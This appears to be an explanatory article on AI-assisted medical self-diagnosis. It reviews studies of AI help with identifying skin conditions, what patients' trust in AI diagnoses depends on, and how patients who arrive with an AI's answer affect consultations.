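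In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT article, Zewe mentions that a possible remedy could be for users to give their own diagnosis first and for the AI to then suggest other conditions to consider. The evidence that this prevents errors is weak, but judging first didn't reduce final accuracy in these experiments, so an app developer would lose little by trying it.

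### Looking up a skin condition

People who search for a rash online usually have to find its name among hundreds of possibilities. In Sayres and Liu (2026), in *Research into how AI can help users understand skin conditions*, two Google researchers describe a study of this task that they and their colleagues published in *JAMA Dermatology*. The 2,345 participants saw photographs and medical histories of real patients and imagined that the condition was their own. The team randomly divided them into three groups:

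- One group used whatever search tools they normally would.
- Another used a prototype that displayed three to seven conditions predicted by an AI, with textbook photographs and information on symptoms and treatment.
- The last group used the same display, but the conditions came from a panel of dermatologists. This imitated an AI that always agrees with experts.

In *An AI-powered dermatology program led to more confident, accurate diagnoses* (Lutton, 2026), 7.9% of the first group named a correct condition, compared with 22.8% of those who used the AI and 36.2% of those who saw the dermatologists' list. Most people couldn't identify the condition even with that list, probably because different rashes can look alike to an untrained eye.

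The AI also made people more willing to name a condition at all. Subtracting the correct answers from all the answers gives the share of people who named a wrong one:

| | Usual search tools | AI's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Named a correct condition | 7.9% | 22.8% |
| Named a wrong condition | 33.3% | 39.5% |
| Named no condition | 58.8% | 37.7% |

For every 100 people, the AI produced about 15 more correct disease names and six more wrong ones. This is a clear improvement overall, but more patients would see a doctor with the wrong disease in mind.

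Knowing the name of a condition did little to help people decide what to do. About 60% of the first group chose an appropriate next step, such as a home remedy or an urgent appointment. The dermatologists' list raised this to 63.5%, and the AI's suggestions made no significant difference. People who used the AI were slightly more likely to choose a less urgent step than a dermatologist would (30%, compared with 27% of the first group). Sayres and Liu think the information may have been too general, because it described each condition without accounting for how severe the case was.

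The study can't show how much the photographs and descriptions contributed, because no group saw a list of names without them. Participants were also judging someone else's skin, without the itch or worry that might have changed their decisions. According to HCPLive (2026), both researchers reported owning Google stock, which gives them a financial interest in the result.

### What patients' trust depends on

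Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries for *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*. The patients were generally positive about AI but preferred explainable systems and physician-led decisions. The hospitals did not choose patients at random, so the results may not represent patients in those countries.

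Interviews suggest that patients often want explanations to come from their doctor. In *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics*, participants did not think they needed to understand how the AI worked. Many were willing to trust it if health professionals endorsed it, and they valued professionals' ability to explain results and treatment options. One man said of the AI, "I have no basis to question it". *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a 2026 study, similarly found that patients trusted the physician, not the system. Among the acne patients, 67.5% wanted a professional to confirm any advice from AI.

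Trust may also depend on opinions patients already hold. *Trust in AI-Supported Screening in General Practice Among Urban and Rural Citizens* found that people's general attitude to AI in medicine accounted for about half of the variation in how much they trusted an AI diagnosis. A strong link is unsurprising because the two questions are so similar, but it suggests that one good explanation may not change a sceptic's mind.

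Reviews of this research have not established whether patients trust AI diagnoses that come with explanations. *Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care*, a systematic review, found concerns about trust and accountability in 13 studies and about the effect on the physician-patient relationship in 11. Because it covers AI in health care generally, it doesn't show how explanations would affect those concerns.

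### Patients who arrive with an answer

A convincing explanation from an AI may prepare a patient better for a consultation, or it may make the patient harder to help. According to Columbia DBMI, if the AI was wrong, the doctor has to find the right diagnosis and also persuade the patient to give up the wrong one.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ding and Wang, 2026) provides evidence for the first possibility. Ding and Wang interviewed 48 people in China who had asked AI about their symptoms, and surveyed another 546. Many interviewees said they understood their doctors better and asked more focused questions. One had a painful gum infection and feared having a tooth removed. After learning from an AI that rinsing out the infected area might help, the patient asked the dentist to try that first, and the dentist agreed.

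In the survey, people who thought more highly of the AI's explanations also reported taking a more active part in consultations and trusting their physicians more. This doesn't show that the AI caused either, because everyone in the survey had chosen to use AI and rated its explanations themselves. They might well have given a high rating to an explanation that was convincing but wrong.

Patients' trust in their doctors also depended partly on whether the AI agreed with the doctor. Agreement strengthened trust, which is a good outcome only if both are right. In one interview, a patient with radiating pain had learned from an AI that it could be shingles. The first doctor saw no rash and recommended a breast examination. After another doctor confirmed that shingles can cause such pain, the patient trusted the first doctor less. A wrong answer from an AI could similarly make a patient lose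 trust in a doctor who was right.

Many of the people interviewed didn't tell their doctors that they had used AI, because they feared the doctor would feel distrusted. Those who did generally said their doctors responded well. Not telling the doctor can affect the diagnosis as well as the relationship. For example, a patient who has read in an AI's answer that an irregular border is a sign of melanoma may then describe her mole that way. The doctor may take this as her own observation, when she may have noticed the border only because the AI mentioned it.

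Patients and clinicians can avoid this problem by using the AI together. Sayres and Liu describe a study in which 110 people with skin concerns used an app and then saw a clinician, with the app still available during the consultation. The clinicians judged its predictions consistent with their own assessment 86% of the time and found it helpful 92% of the time. These are the clinicians' opinions, and the app was usually right, so the study provides little evidence about consultations in which a patient firmly believes a wrong answer.

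If a patient arrives convinced that she has diabetes, a blood test can show whether she is right. False reassurance is more dangerous, because a person persuaded by an app's explanation that a melanoma is harmless may never see a doctor who could correct the mistake.
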